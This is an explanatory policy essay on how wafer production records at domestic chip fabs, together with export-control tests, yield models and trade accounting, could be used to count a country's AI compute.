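# Wafer production records at domestic chip fabs as a basis for counting AI compute

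## How a fab makes AI chips and what it records at each step

Wafer production records are the data a chip factory, or fab, keeps on the silicon discs it turns into chips. They cover when each wafer entered production, which steps it went through, how many working chips came off it and where they went. Engineers keep these records to run the factory, but governments might also want them to count AI computing power ("compute"). AI models train and run on specialised chips, so a state that wants to regulate AI, or make commitments to other states about it, needs to know how much compute exists on its territory and who received it. It could ask data centre owners or chip sellers. It could also require every onshore fab, meaning any chip factory on its territory whoever owns it, to report the wafers it starts, the working chips it obtains and the customers it ships to. No government appears to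 run such a system in full.

Fabs are an attractive place to collect records because only a handful can make the processor inside an AI accelerator, the packaged product that data centres install to train and run models. The database behind the OECD's *The chip landscape* holds 1,433 fabs, built or planned. According to the research group Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating chip supply, the leading accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all use processors from the 3- or 5-nanometre generations of one Taiwanese company, TSMC, which has roughly 90% of world capacity at those generations. TSMC was ramping up production of its newer 2-nanometre generation in just two places, Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, at the time of Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*.

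The same concentration limits what most governments can learn at home. The US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, estimated that the United States hosts 12% of the world's wafer fabrication and under 2% of its packaging and testing (BIS, 2023). For that 12%, though, fab records would replace much weaker data, the capacity figures in the OECD's database. These figures give only the most wafers that a fab could process, and they rest on estimates from commercial data providers. The OECD calls the estimates educated guesses, says a confidence interval would be meaningless for them, and adds that they probably understate capacity in China.

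### The companies involved

Several companies help produce an AI chip. A chip designer such as Nvidia or AMD draws up the circuit and sells the finished product. A foundry manufactures chips to other companies' designs. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the US rule on what foundries must check about their customers, calls such a company a "front-end fabricator". A packaging firm, which the rule calls an OSAT (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test), mounts the bare chips in a package and tests the result. A memory maker such as SK Hynix or Micron supplies high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor in the package and feeds it data.

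One company can fill more than one of these roles. TSMC packages many of the accelerators whose processors it makes, and a few manufacturers design their own chips. But the records are still divided by role, and each company keeps the ones it needs for its own work.

### From blank wafer to finished wafer

A wafer start is one blank wafer entering production. Wafers for advanced processors are 12 inches (300 millimetres) across. Fabs release wafers in lots, groups that travel together in a carrier, which commonly holds 25 wafers. At release, the factory's control software, called a manufacturing execution system, opens a history for the lot with a lot number, a product code, the sequence of steps to follow and the number of wafers. This is the earliest record a government could use. It links a quantity of silicon to a date and an order months before there are any chips to count.

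The fab then builds the circuit in layers. For each layer, machines clean the wafer, deposit or implant material, coat the surface with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto it through a mask, etch away what the pattern leaves exposed, strip the film and inspect the result. The order varies from layer to layer, and each lot of wafers returns to the same machines many times. David Isaacs of the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US trade body, told a Senate committee that getting from silicon to a packaged chip takes between 1,000 and 1,500 steps, depending on the chip's complexity, with hundreds of those steps in the wafer alone (Isaacs 2025).

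Each completed step leaves an entry in the lot history. The terms used are fairly standard. For example, *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026), a paper on controlling the flow of work through a fab, defines a "move out" as the completion of an operation on a lot, and a lot "on hold" as one whose processing has stopped. The entries are good enough for someone who was not on the factory floor to reconstruct what happened there. The doctoral thesis *Modelling and Control of Production Systems based on Observed Inter-event Times* (2022) used lot trace data from Bosch's fab in Reutlingen, Germany, to build a dataset for estimating how long each product spends in production. An inspector could use the same kind of data as a basis for counting AI compute.

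The largest manufacturers may already keep these histories in linked systems. TSMC coordinates its six biggest fabs, with a combined capacity of more than 13 million wafers in 2025, through one central platform. All six are in Taiwan, so they don't include the company's Arizona plant, which a US reporting rule would cover.

Fabs rework some wafers and scrap others. When inspection shows a misaligned pattern, operators can often strip the film and expose the layer again, which is called rework. Rework adds entries to the lot history without adding wafers, so counting operations instead of wafers would give too high a total. When a wafer breaks or has a defect beyond repair, the fab scraps it and subtracts it from the lot's count, normally noting the step and the reason. The line yield is the share of started wafers that finish processing without being scrapped. Only the fab holds the scrap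 record, and it has its own reason to keep the record accurate, because its engineers use it to find the causes of losses. However, a scrap entry alone does not prove that anyone destroyed the wafer.

Fabs start some wafers that they don't intend to sell, to check equipment and develop new processes, and the OECD's database includes 145 research and pilot lines. A rule for reporting wafer starts would have to specify whether these wafers count. Fabs also sometimes stop wafers partway and store them in a "wafer bank", so that they can later make different products from the same stock. An explainer on EmbeddedRelated, written by an engineer at the chipmaker Microchip, quotes the 2013 annual report of Pericom Semiconductor, which kept a wafer bank and could finish wafers from it in as little as five weeks. Pericom made much simpler parts than AI processors, but the practice shows why a wafer's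 start date isn't enough to determine its finish date.

### Testing, grading and storing the dies

A finished wafer carries many rectangular copies of the same design, called dies, which become separate chips when the wafer is cut. A 12-inch wafer gives dozens of usable accelerator dies. Before the wafer is cut, a machine tests each die electrically by touching fine probes to its contacts, usually in the fab itself. According to the EmbeddedRelated explainer, each wafer has an identifier, typically scribed on its margin, and the test results go into a database that forms a "wafer map" showing which dies passed and which failed.

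The die test map is probably the most useful of these records to a government, since it is the first to show how many working chips the wafers yielded. Copies may also exist outside the fab, because whoever assembles the packages needs the map to know which dies to pick up, and the designer needs the results to judge its product.

Die yield is the share of dies on finished wafers that pass testing. Suppose a fab starts 1,000 wafers and finishes 960, so its line yield is 96%. If each finished wafer carries 60 dies, there are 57,600 dies, and if 40,320 of them pass, the die yield is 70%. In a report, "yield" alone could refer to either figure or to their product.

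Pass and fail are also too coarse for AI chips. A large processor contains many copies of the same calculating unit, so a designer can switch off a few faulty ones and sell the die at a lower grade. Such dies count as working in the die yield. The map, or a grading file attached to it, may put each die in a class, but the designer decides how to sell each class and can change the cut-offs as production improves. Two dies from one wafer can therefore end up in products of different speeds, and a fab that knows each die's class may not know which product it went into.

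After testing, wafers may go straight to packaging or wait in a "die bank", a store at the fab, the packaging firm or a third company's site. Manufacturers like to hold stock this way because it is compact and cheap. The explainer quotes the finance chief of Analog Devices, another chipmaker, who put the cost at about "ten cents on the dollar". Manufacturers rarely publish how much stock they hold in die banks. This complicates a count of compute, because the chips work and are months past the last entry in the lot history, but nobody can use them until they are packaged.

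### Dispatch, packaging and final test

When wafers leave the fab, the foundry creates a shipping record and an invoice, which together normally include the product code, quantity, customer and delivery address. These are the only fab records that include a recipient, and engineers, accountants and customs officers all use them. However, the recipient is generally a designer or a packaging firm. The customer and delivery address also may not match, because a designer can buy wafers that the foundry ships directly to another company's plant or to another of its own buildings.

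The packaging plant cuts the wafer, discards the dies that failed, and mounts the good ones. Most high-end accelerators use CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), which TSMC describes as joining several logic chips and stacks of HBM in one package. The HBM comes from a different manufacturer, often in a different country, and must be on hand before this step can begin. An accelerator may hold one large processor die or several, so a packaging firm's count of finished units will not match the fab's count of dies even if both are correct. Some packages also fail, which can destroy the dies and memory already attached. Those losses appear in the packaging firm's records but don't change the fab's die count.

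Final test is the last step and the first time anyone measures a complete accelerator. The unit usually gets a serial number at this point that stays with it. The test results belong to the designer and the packaging firm. The designer then sells the accelerator to a server maker, a cloud company or a distributor and records the sale in its books. A foundry that only made the dies takes no part in the sale.

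### How long it takes

Cycle time is the time from a lot's release to the end of its last step. It consists of processing, transport and waiting, and wafers spend most of it queuing for machines. A common rule of thumb estimates cycle time in days per mask layer. The EmbeddedRelated explainer cites a 2017 interview in which Robert Leachman of the University of California, Berkeley, put the average at 1 to 1.5 days per layer. He expected about 100 layers at the 5-nanometre generation without extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which reduces the number of layers. At that rate, 100 layers would take 14 to 21 weeks. The Semiconductor Industry Association gave a similar figure in 2021, with 14 to 20 weeks for an advanced wafer and 12 for an average one.

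Packaging and testing come on top.

| Stage | Weeks | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer start to finished wafer, advanced process | 14–20 | Semiconductor Industry Association, in EmbeddedRelated |
| Wafer test and cutting | 1–4 | Epoch AI |
| Packaging, final assembly and test | about 8 | Epoch AI |
| Wafer start to finished accelerator | about 23–32 | Sum of the rows above |

The total of five to seven months is an illustration, not a measurement of any one product. Other estimates are similar. The Electronic Components Industry Association gives 12 weeks on average to more than six months for the whole sequence, including four to eight weeks for assembly and test, depending on the complexity of both stages. The Semiconductor Industry Association gives up to 26 weeks but calls this the "lead time". The EmbeddedRelated explainer rightly objects that lead time runs from the customer's order and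 can be very different. Servers, networking and installation add more weeks before the accelerator is in use.

A lag of this size matters because the industry is growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's output of finished 3-nanometre wafers rose by about a third in six months, from about 302,000 in the second quarter of 2025 to 400,000 in the fourth. During such growth, a government that used the wafers started in a quarter to measure the accelerators delivered in that quarter would overstate deliveries substantially, and after a downturn it would understate them. The lag can also change. When TSMC was preparing its 3-nanometre generation, SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, interpreted a delay of three to four months in the start of production as a delay of about six months in wafer shipments, because the new process took longer to run.

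The delay is useful because a fab that promptly reported its wafer starts would give a government about half a year's notice of new compute, which no register of data centres could do.

### Capacity, starts, output and sales

News reports and official documents use four different quantities almost interchangeably. If a reporting rule did the same, nobody could add up the numbers it collected.

Capacity is the number of wafers a fab could process. It is usually measured in "wafer starts per month", a misleading name because the OECD defines it as the maximum number of wafers a fab can process in a month, regardless of the type of chip, the size of the die or the yield. An idle fab therefore has the same capacity as a full one. Actual starts are the blank wafers that entered production. Output can mean finished wafers, working dies or packaged accelerators, so an output figure has to specify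 which. Sales are what a company invoiced, and they can trail output by weeks or by several quarters.

TSMC's figures for 2025 illustrate the gap between two of these. TSMC puts its annual capacity at more than 17 million 12-inch-equivalent wafers, and its *Quarterly Management Report* (2026) lists shipments of 15.022 million, at most 88% of capacity. These two figures are not enough for an outsider to work out how much of the difference came from idle machinery, scrap and wafers still in process at the end of the year, but lot histories would be.

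Wafer counts also come in different units. TSMC converts its smaller wafers into 12-inch equivalents, while the OECD converts all wafers into 8-inch equivalents. A 12-inch wafer has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one, so the same fab's wafer count is more than twice as high in the OECD's unit.

Press reports often fail to distinguish capacity from wafer starts. In August 2026, TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026) relayed a Taiwanese newspaper's report that TSMC could reach 180,000 3-nanometre wafers a month. The headline referred to starts, but the text described expanding capacity. If the figure meant starts and the fabs reached it at the beginning of October, they would not finish wafers at that rate until January or February 2027, because each wafer takes 14 to 20 weeks.

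Sales are the most public of the four quantities and the furthest from production. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, including $8.8 billion of work in process and $8.8 billion of finished goods. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that the company had about 700,000 H200 accelerators in stock at the end of 2025, probably meant for Chinese customers once the US government allowed the exports. Sales figures would omit all of these accelerators. Fab records would have included their dies long before, but wouldn't show that the accelerators were still in stock.

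A foundry has a count of the wafers it makes in each process generation, but outsiders currently have to estimate the number from revenue. Epoch AI divides the revenue that TSMC reports for each generation by an estimated price per wafer. For 3-nanometre wafers in 2025, its results were 4% to 13% above SemiAnalysis's estimates, depending on the quarter. The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, and Epoch AI suggests that its assumption of one fixed price may explain the difference.

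### What the fab does not know

A foundry can report fairly precisely how many wafers of a given product code it made, for which customer and by which process. From this, a government can infer much less of what it wants to know about AI compute than one might expect.

TSMC uses its 3- and 5-nanometre process families for smartphones as well as high-performance computing, so the process generation does not identify an AI chip. The total number of wafers does not help much either. Epoch AI estimates that the two families came to about 3.4 million wafers in 2025, less than a quarter of what TSMC shipped, and only part of them were for accelerators. Separating AI wafers from the rest requires knowing what each product code stands for, and TSMC manufactured 12,682 products for 534 customers that year. A code's meaning is obvious when the customer is well known but harder to determine when the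 customer is unfamiliar.

Performance is even harder for a foundry to determine. US export rules measure it as total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on, using whichever number format gives the highest result. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of 16,000. A government can add up TPP across many chips, which makes it a natural unit for a national total. But a foundry does not need the figure to make the chip, and BIS found several reasons why it may not be able to work it out. Its contract may forbid it to analyse the customer's design file, the file may not make performance easy to assess, and the customer may lie. The final package may also contain more than the foundry made. Under an earlier US guideline, foundries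 were supposed to be suspicious of products with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM, but BIS pointed out that a customer could order a die just under that count and have a packaging firm build it into a product over the performance limit.

The agency responded by relying on facts a foundry can check. The process generation is "immediately verifiable by the foundry", and the foundry and packaging firm can establish the transistor count by talking to each other. Neither measures compute, so a government that collected only these facts would still need the designer, or its own engineers, to turn them into TPP.

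Of everyone in the supply chain, the end user is furthest from the fab. TSMC wrote in its 2024 annual report that its role in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses the products that contain its chips. TSMC has an interest in saying this, because it also serves as a defence, but it had a recent case in mind. The Taipei Times (2025) noted that the report came out months after AI chips made by TSMC were found to have reached Huawei, a Chinese company under US sanctions, through intermediaries. TSMC's invoices would have named whoever placed the order rather than Huawei.

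Even a perfect list of buyers would not fully show who uses the chips, because the owner of an accelerator can rent it to someone in another country. In November 2026 the United States began to require licences for advanced chips going to data centres that provide a significant amount of compute to companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary of the rule, gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12,000,000, or 750 chips of the kind in the example above. Those 750 chips might come from a few dozen wafers, and the lot histories of those wafers would be the same whoever used the chips.

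## Converting wafer counts into AI compute

The government converts a wafer count into a compute figure in three steps. It identifies which wafers carry AI chips, works out how many accelerators those wafers will yield, and multiplies by the performance of each accelerator. An outsider can already do this arithmetic but has to guess most of the inputs, and a wrong guess about die yield alone can shift the answer by more than a quarter.

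### Deciding which wafers count

Phone chips and accelerators are made with the same processes, so a government needs a test it can apply to each chip. Counting every advanced wafer would cover most of TSMC's business. Processes of 7 nanometres and below brought in 74% of its 2025 wafer revenue, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026).

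US export law contains a detailed test, which BIS wrote in January 2025 to decide which shipments need an export licence. It applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, so a domestic counting rule would have to borrow it. A foundry or packaging firm that wants to ship a logic chip must start by presuming that the chip is a controlled data-centre chip if it is made at the 16/14-nanometre node or below, or has non-planar transistors (which stand up from the silicon surface instead of lying flat). This category covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, plus chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and unusually high performance for their area.

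The easiest way to overcome the presumption is with a datasheet from an approved or authorized designer stating that the chip's performance is below the controlled level. Approved designers are those the US government has vetted and listed. Authorized designers are unlisted but meet set criteria, and the foundry must report their orders. BIS's first list of 33 approved designers included Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet and Amazon, which design accelerators, and Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek, which design phone processors. The companies behind much of the world's advanced silicon can therefore overcome the presumption with their own figures.

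Chips from other designers need a transistor count. If the foundry packages the chip itself and does so outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (which include China), it can attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. A packaging firm on BIS's approved list can also attest to this. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for shipments completed in 2027 and 40 billion for those completed in 2029 or later. The rule gives no separate figure for 2028.

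The foundry estimates the transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. In a 2023 answer about a related measure, performance density, BIS told companies to count the area of the whole logic die, including any memory built into it. If the same applies here, the foundry needs only the die's outer dimensions, which it already has. The foundry then adds up the counts for every advanced logic die in the package, so a designer cannot get under the limit by splitting one large processor into several small dies.

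Suppose a process fits 100 million transistors into a square millimetre. An 800 mm² accelerator die has an approximated transistor count of 80 billion, far above the limit, and a 100 mm² phone processor has 10 billion. On a denser process with 250 million per square millimetre, the phone processor has 25 billion, and any chip of 120 mm² or more fails the test. A fixed limit therefore catches smaller chips with each new generation, which may be why BIS planned to raise it for packages without HBM.

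The method also tends to overestimate, because few designs fill the die as densely as the process allows. BIS accepts that the result may be "significantly higher than the true transistor count" and, for close cases, lets the foundry estimate the number from the customer's design file instead. The overestimate is harmless in licensing, where a chip that passes is almost certainly below the limit, but it would cause a census to count some ordinary processors as AI hardware. A government could safely use the transistor count to exclude chips, but it would need the datasheet to confirm that the remaining chips are AI hardware.

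### What changed in November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, changed who can use the transistor count. According to its summary, the rule gives designers in places that need a licence for advanced AI chips fewer ways to overcome the presumption. The summary mentions no new node, formula or transistor limit. Morrison Foerster likewise describes the change as depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based.

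Six of the 24 approved packaging firms are based in South Korea. In the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times, 이 (2026), *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, reported that a transistor count from the foundry or packaging firm no longer helps if the designer is located or headquartered in China, Russia or another country of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The article still gives 30 billion transistors as the standard limit. It says the change is meant to stop Chinese-funded shell companies in Southeast Asia from ordering AI chips in pieces small enough to fall under that limit.

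That seems a sensible way to close a loophole, but it makes the legal category less suitable for counting. If an unapproved Malaysian company now orders a small camera chip on an advanced process, the foundry must presume that it is a data-centre chip, however few transistors it has. A count of every chip under the presumption would include it. A counting rule should probably keep the transistor test for all designers and treat the designer's location as a reason for closer checks.

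### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) asked BIS to change several parts of the test. It was mainly worried about the burden on exporters, but most of its points also matter for counting AI compute.

Multi-project wafers let several customers share the cost of making prototypes. Each design usually gets a few hundred dies per batch. The association wanted BIS to exempt these wafers or, failing that, to exempt up to 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per production run for each end user. Such quantities hardly matter in a national total, since 10 wafers are 0.1% of what a fab starts in a month if it starts 10,000. But the proposed cap applied to each run, so repeated orders could add up. At a TPP of 16,000 each, 600 full-size accelerator dies would total 9.6 million, not far below the 12 million at which BIS now requires a licence for data centres serving Chinese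 companies. Shared wafers also can't be assigned to a single product or customer, which is a good reason to report dies as well as wafers.

The association also asked for an exemption for test chips that a foundry makes to check its own process. These may go to a packaging firm, but they come back to the foundry and never become products, so a count of AI compute should exclude them. Reporting them on a separate line would still be better than omitting them from the records, because otherwise the wafers started would not match the wafers accounted for.

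"Dummy" transistors are a more technical problem. They do no computing, but designers add them so that etching and polishing work evenly across the die. The association wanted BIS to exclude them explicitly. This would not affect the density-times-area method, which does not depend on the layout. It would matter when a foundry counts from the design file, because the rule refers to "both active and passive" transistors without mentioning dummies. Two foundries could therefore reach different totals for the same chip near the limit.

 

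The objection about timing is the strongest. A foundry may need the packaging firm's attestation before it ships the wafers, when no finished package exists. The packaging firm can only describe the design it plans to build, and the association called an accurate attestation at that stage impossible. A count based on wafers would have the same weakness, because the foundry could only forecast the number of dies per package and whether the package will include HBM. Someone would have to correct those entries after packaging, two months or more later.

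Finally, the association wanted an exemption for chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which it considered unlikely to be used in AI training. This would spare a government many reports on small chips. On its own, the exemption would leave a gap, because four dies of 9 billion transistors each in one package exceed the 30 billion limit. To close this gap, the association offered to restrict the exemption to chips without HBM or an equivalent, such as a direct connection between dies. With that restriction, the exemption looks reasonable for a counting rule too.

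### From wafers to working dies

Once the government knows which wafers carry accelerators, it needs the number of dies on each. A common approximation is:

N ≈ πd²/4A − πd/√(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter in millimetres and A is the area of one die in square millimetres. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300 mm wafer and an 800 mm² die, the formula gives 88.4 − 23.6 = 64.8, or 64 whole dies. For a 100 mm² die it gives 640. The area lost at the edge is about 27% of the wafer for the large die and about 9% for the small one.

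The actual number of dies per wafer depends on the die's shape, the width of the saw lines and the unusable margin at the wafer's edge. A foundry doesn't need the formula, because its wafer map lists every die position. An outsider whose estimate of the die's area is off by 50 mm² would get 60 or 69 dies instead of 64.

Die yield is much harder to estimate from outside. The usual models start from the defect density D, the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. If defects land independently of one another, the chance that a die has none follows the Poisson distribution:

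Y = e^(−DA)

In this formula, A is in square centimetres, so an 800 mm² die has an area of 8. Real defects tend to cluster, for instance where a machine has scratched the wafer or shed particles. Clustering raises the yield for a given number of defects, because more of them fall on dies that are already ruined. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) prefers the negative binomial model for this reason. *Chiplet-Gym* (2024), a paper on designing accelerators from several small dies, gives it as:

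Y = (1 + DA/α)^(−α)

The cluster parameter α is small when defects cluster strongly, and as it grows, the result approaches the Poisson figure. For a 7-nanometre process, *Simultaneous Multi-die Floorplanning and Technology Assignment* (2025) uses 0.09 defects per square centimetre and an α of 10. *Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs* (2026) uses a third formula, the Murphy model, with 0.1 defects per square centimetre and an allowance for parts of the die where a defect does no harm.

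The choice of model matters little. The table shows each model's result for an 800 mm² die with 0.09 defects per square centimetre, without that allowance.

| Model | Die yield |
|---|---|
| Poisson | 49% |
| Negative binomial, α = 10 | 50% |
| Murphy | 51% |
| Negative binomial, α = 2 | 54% |

The defect density matters far more. With α at 10, halving the density from 0.09 to 0.045 defects per square centimetre raises the yield from 50% to 70%, and a density of 0.02 raises it to 85%. Only the foundry knows the true value, which it keeps as a trade secret. A fab's average yield would be a poor substitute, because yield depends heavily on die size. At a density of 0.09, a 100 mm² phone processor has a yield of 91%, while the accelerator made on the same production line has a yield of 50%.

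### Salvaged dies

These formulas give the share of dies with no fatal defect, but designers also sell dies with a few faulty parts switched off. Suppose that 80% of an accelerator die consists of identical calculating units, that each defect there disables one unit, and that the designer accepts one disabled unit per die. Under the Poisson model, with 0.09 defects per square centimetre, 49% of the dies are perfect but 77% are good enough to sell. An outsider who used the textbook formula would undercount the saleable dies by more than a third.

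Salvage also means that working dies differ in performance. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling* accounts for this by simulating random faults and recording the average number of working cores per chip alongside the yield. A government could similarly ask for the number of working dies in each grade, and the designer would then match each grade to products.

### From dies to accelerators

The number of accelerators depends on how many dies go into each package and how many packages survive assembly. *CATCH* (2025), a cost model for chips built from several dies, multiplies die yield by assembly yield and by a "quality yield", the chance that the dies in the assembly are good. The quality yield is needed because wafer tests can miss faults.

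Packaging losses grow with the number of parts. *Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs* assumes a 99% packaging yield for each die and multiplies these yields together. This gives a yield of 95% for a package with five parts and 90% for one with two processor dies and eight stacks of HBM.

The example below uses a hypothetical fab that starts 10,000 wafers a month, all for one accelerator model with two 800 mm² dies. The line yield is 95%, each wafer has 64 candidate dies, and the packaging yield is 95%. The middle column assumes a die yield of 70%, including salvaged dies, and the other two show the results at different die yields.

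| Monthly quantity | 50% die yield | 70% die yield | 85% die yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers started | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wafers finished | 9,500 | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Candidate dies | 608,000 | 608,000 | 608,000 |
| Working dies | 304,000 | 425,600 | 516,800 |
| Packages begun | 152,000 | 212,800 | 258,400 |
| Finished accelerators | 144,400 | 202,160 | 245,480 |

The central case gives about 202,000 accelerators a month, or 20 for every wafer started. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) roughly estimates the world's annual production of AI hardware at the equivalent of 5 million Nvidia Blackwell chips. The imaginary fab would make 2.4 million accelerators a year, nearly half as many, while starting only a small fraction as many wafers as TSMC.

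### From accelerators to TPP

The government converts accelerator counts into compute by multiplying each product's quantity by its TPP. Datasheets usually give operations per second instead, and BIS sets rules for converting that figure to TPP. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. The speed must be the theoretical maximum for "dense" calculation, in which the chip does all the arithmetic. Some datasheets advertise a "sparse" speed, which relies on skipping zeros and is often twice as high.

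At the legal threshold of 4,800 TPP each, 202,160 accelerators come to a minimum of about 0.97 billion TPP. For a more realistic figure, *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* puts the combined peak speed of its 5 million chips at around 10²² operations per second, or about 2,000 trillion per chip. If these are 16-bit operations, each chip has a TPP of 32,000, and the example fab's monthly output comes to about 6.5 billion TPP. The lower and higher die yields give 4.6 billion and 7.9 billion. If they are 8-bit operations, these three totals would be half as large. This estimate gives only a sense of scale, so an actual count should use the datasheet of the exact product.

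### Which inputs matter most

The calculation multiplies its inputs together, so a 10% error in any one of them changes the total by about 10%. The inputs that matter most are therefore the ones an outsider could plausibly get most wrong. The ranges below are illustrative assumptions, ranked by their effect on the total.

| Input | Value in the example | Plausible range | Effect on total TPP | Who knows the true value |
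|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wafers that carry accelerators | All | Small share to all | More than tenfold | Designer and foundry |
| TPP per accelerator | 32,000 | 16,000–64,000 | −50% to +100% | Designer |
| Die yield | 70% | 50–85% | −29% to +21% | Foundry |
| Wafer starts | 10,000 | 10,000–11,400 | 0 to +14% | Foundry |
| Candidate dies per wafer | 64 | 60–69 | −6% to +8% | Foundry |
| Packaging yield | 95% | 90–99% | −5% to +4% | Packaging firm |
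| Line yield | 95% | 90–98% | −5% to +3% | Foundry |

The first row reflects the small share of advanced wafers that become accelerators. At the example's rates, 5 million accelerators would need about 250,000 wafer starts, a small part of the 3.4 million wafers that Epoch AI estimated for TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre families in 2025. The range for TPP covers errors from using the wrong number format or mistaking a sparse speed for a dense one. The range for wafer starts shows the error from using a fab's capacity in place of its actual starts when it is running at 88% of capacity.

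The table omits the number of dies per package because an error in that number affects the accelerator count more than total compute. Assuming that the accelerator has one die instead of two would double the count. But if the government assigns TPP to each die, 16,000 in this case, total TPP stays the same apart from packaging losses.

Random variation in yield has almost no effect on a national count of working dies. Du, Huang and Zardini (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors*, treat the outcome of fabrication as random and ask how confident a designer can be of getting enough chips, which makes sense for a small order. On one wafer with 64 dies and a 70% yield, the number of working dies would typically vary by about four either way, and by more if defects cluster. Over 608,000 dies, the variation would be under 0.1% if defects were independent.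 Nearly all the error in a national count would come from using the wrong average yield. That error does not shrink as the sample grows, but a report from the foundry can correct it.

The most useful number to request is therefore the count of working dies by product code and grade. It replaces wafer starts, line yield, candidate dies and die yield, leaving packaging yield as the only manufacturing input to estimate, with an error of about 5%. The designer's datasheet would supply the TPP and confirm which product codes are accelerators. The quarterly reports that foundries must already file with BIS for authorized designers cover quantities sold and include no production figures.

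Working dies can be counted only months after the wafers are started, so a government that wants early notice needs records of both wafer starts and working dies. It could forecast output by multiplying wafer starts by the number of working dies per start that the same product achieved in the previous quarter, then replace the forecast when the test results arrive. If the die yield rose from 70% to 75% in the meantime, the forecast would be about 7% too low.

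## From domestic production to a national compute stock

From a count of working dies, a government learns how much its fabs made in a quarter. The compute stock, meaning the total capacity of the AI accelerators in the country on a given date, also depends on what crossed the border, what wore out and what is still waiting for assembly. A balance equation, like the one accountants use for a warehouse, connects the two:

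Closing stock = opening stock + domestic output + imports − exports − retirements − goods still in the pipeline

Every term in the equation must use the same unit. Logic dies are convenient because a die keeps its computing speed when it is packaged, and multiplying by the TPP per die converts the equation to compute. The pipeline consists of working dies in the country that are not yet part of a finished accelerator. In every reporting period after the first, some of those dies were already in the pipeline when the period began, so the government subtracts only the pipeline's growth. If packaging happens in the country, the government must also subtract the dies that packaging destroys.

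Errors in estimating retirements would have little effect on the total for now, although retirements look like the least certain term because owners rarely announce that they have switched off old hardware. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of an Nvidia chip at three to six years, and *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, chips more than three years old make up about 6% of all the compute ever sold, and chips more than six years old make up 0.4%. A bad guess about lifespans would therefore shift the total by a few per cent, though the error would grow if sales levelled off. At the same growth rate, the share of cumulative sales from chips made before reporting began would fall to about 16% after two years.

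### A batch that leaves and comes back

The export and import terms are harder, because US-made AI dies leave the country before they become accelerators. *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026) reports that, as of July 2026, TSMC had made some of the first dies for Nvidia's GB300 in Arizona, but they still had to be flown to Taiwan for packaging.

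Suppose an Arizona fab starts 1,000 wafers for an accelerator with two dies. With a line yield of 95%, 64 dies per wafer and a die yield of 70%, it produces 42,560 working dies. The designer leaves 2,560 in a die bank in Arizona and sends 40,000 to Taiwan, enough for 20,000 packages. Of these, 19,000 pass final test. By the end of the period, 12,000 accelerators have arrived in the United States, 3,000 have gone to buyers in other countries and 4,000 are still in Taiwan. Each die has a TPP of 16,000.

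| Step | Dies | TPP (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic output | +42,560 | +681 |
| Left in the Arizona die bank | −2,560 | −41 |
| Exported to Taiwan | −40,000 | −640 |
| Imported in 12,000 accelerators | +24,000 | +384 |
| Change in US stock | 24,000 | 384 |

The equation gives the right answer, 24,000 dies in 12,000 accelerators, only if the government records both the export of the dies and the import of the accelerators. If it doesn't subtract the exported dies, it counts the returning ones twice and gets 64,000, almost three times the true figure. If it subtracts the exports but misses the imports, perhaps because customs officers class the accelerators as returning US goods or as parts of a server, the batch adds nothing to the stock. If it ignores trade and credits the fab's output to the national stock, the count is 77% too high.

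Packaging losses need no separate entry here, because the 2,000 dies that failed in Taiwan were already counted as exports and never came back. The 4,000 accelerators still in Taiwan are also outside the US pipeline, and will count as imports in the next period if they come to the US.

Trade statistics are a poor basis for measuring either crossing. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (2025) warns that these data track products crossing borders and can look puzzling when the supply chain crosses several. For instance, the United States has a chip trade surplus with South Korea and roughly balanced trade with Taiwan, although it depends on both.

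The safest remedy is to count only finished accelerators, which prevents double counting. Domestic output then means accelerators packaged in the country, and every accelerator that comes from Taiwan is an import, even if its dies were made at a domestic fab. But as long as packaging stays abroad, the fab records would not contribute to the count, which is a drawback for a method based on them. They would still help to check the import figures and give advance notice of imports.

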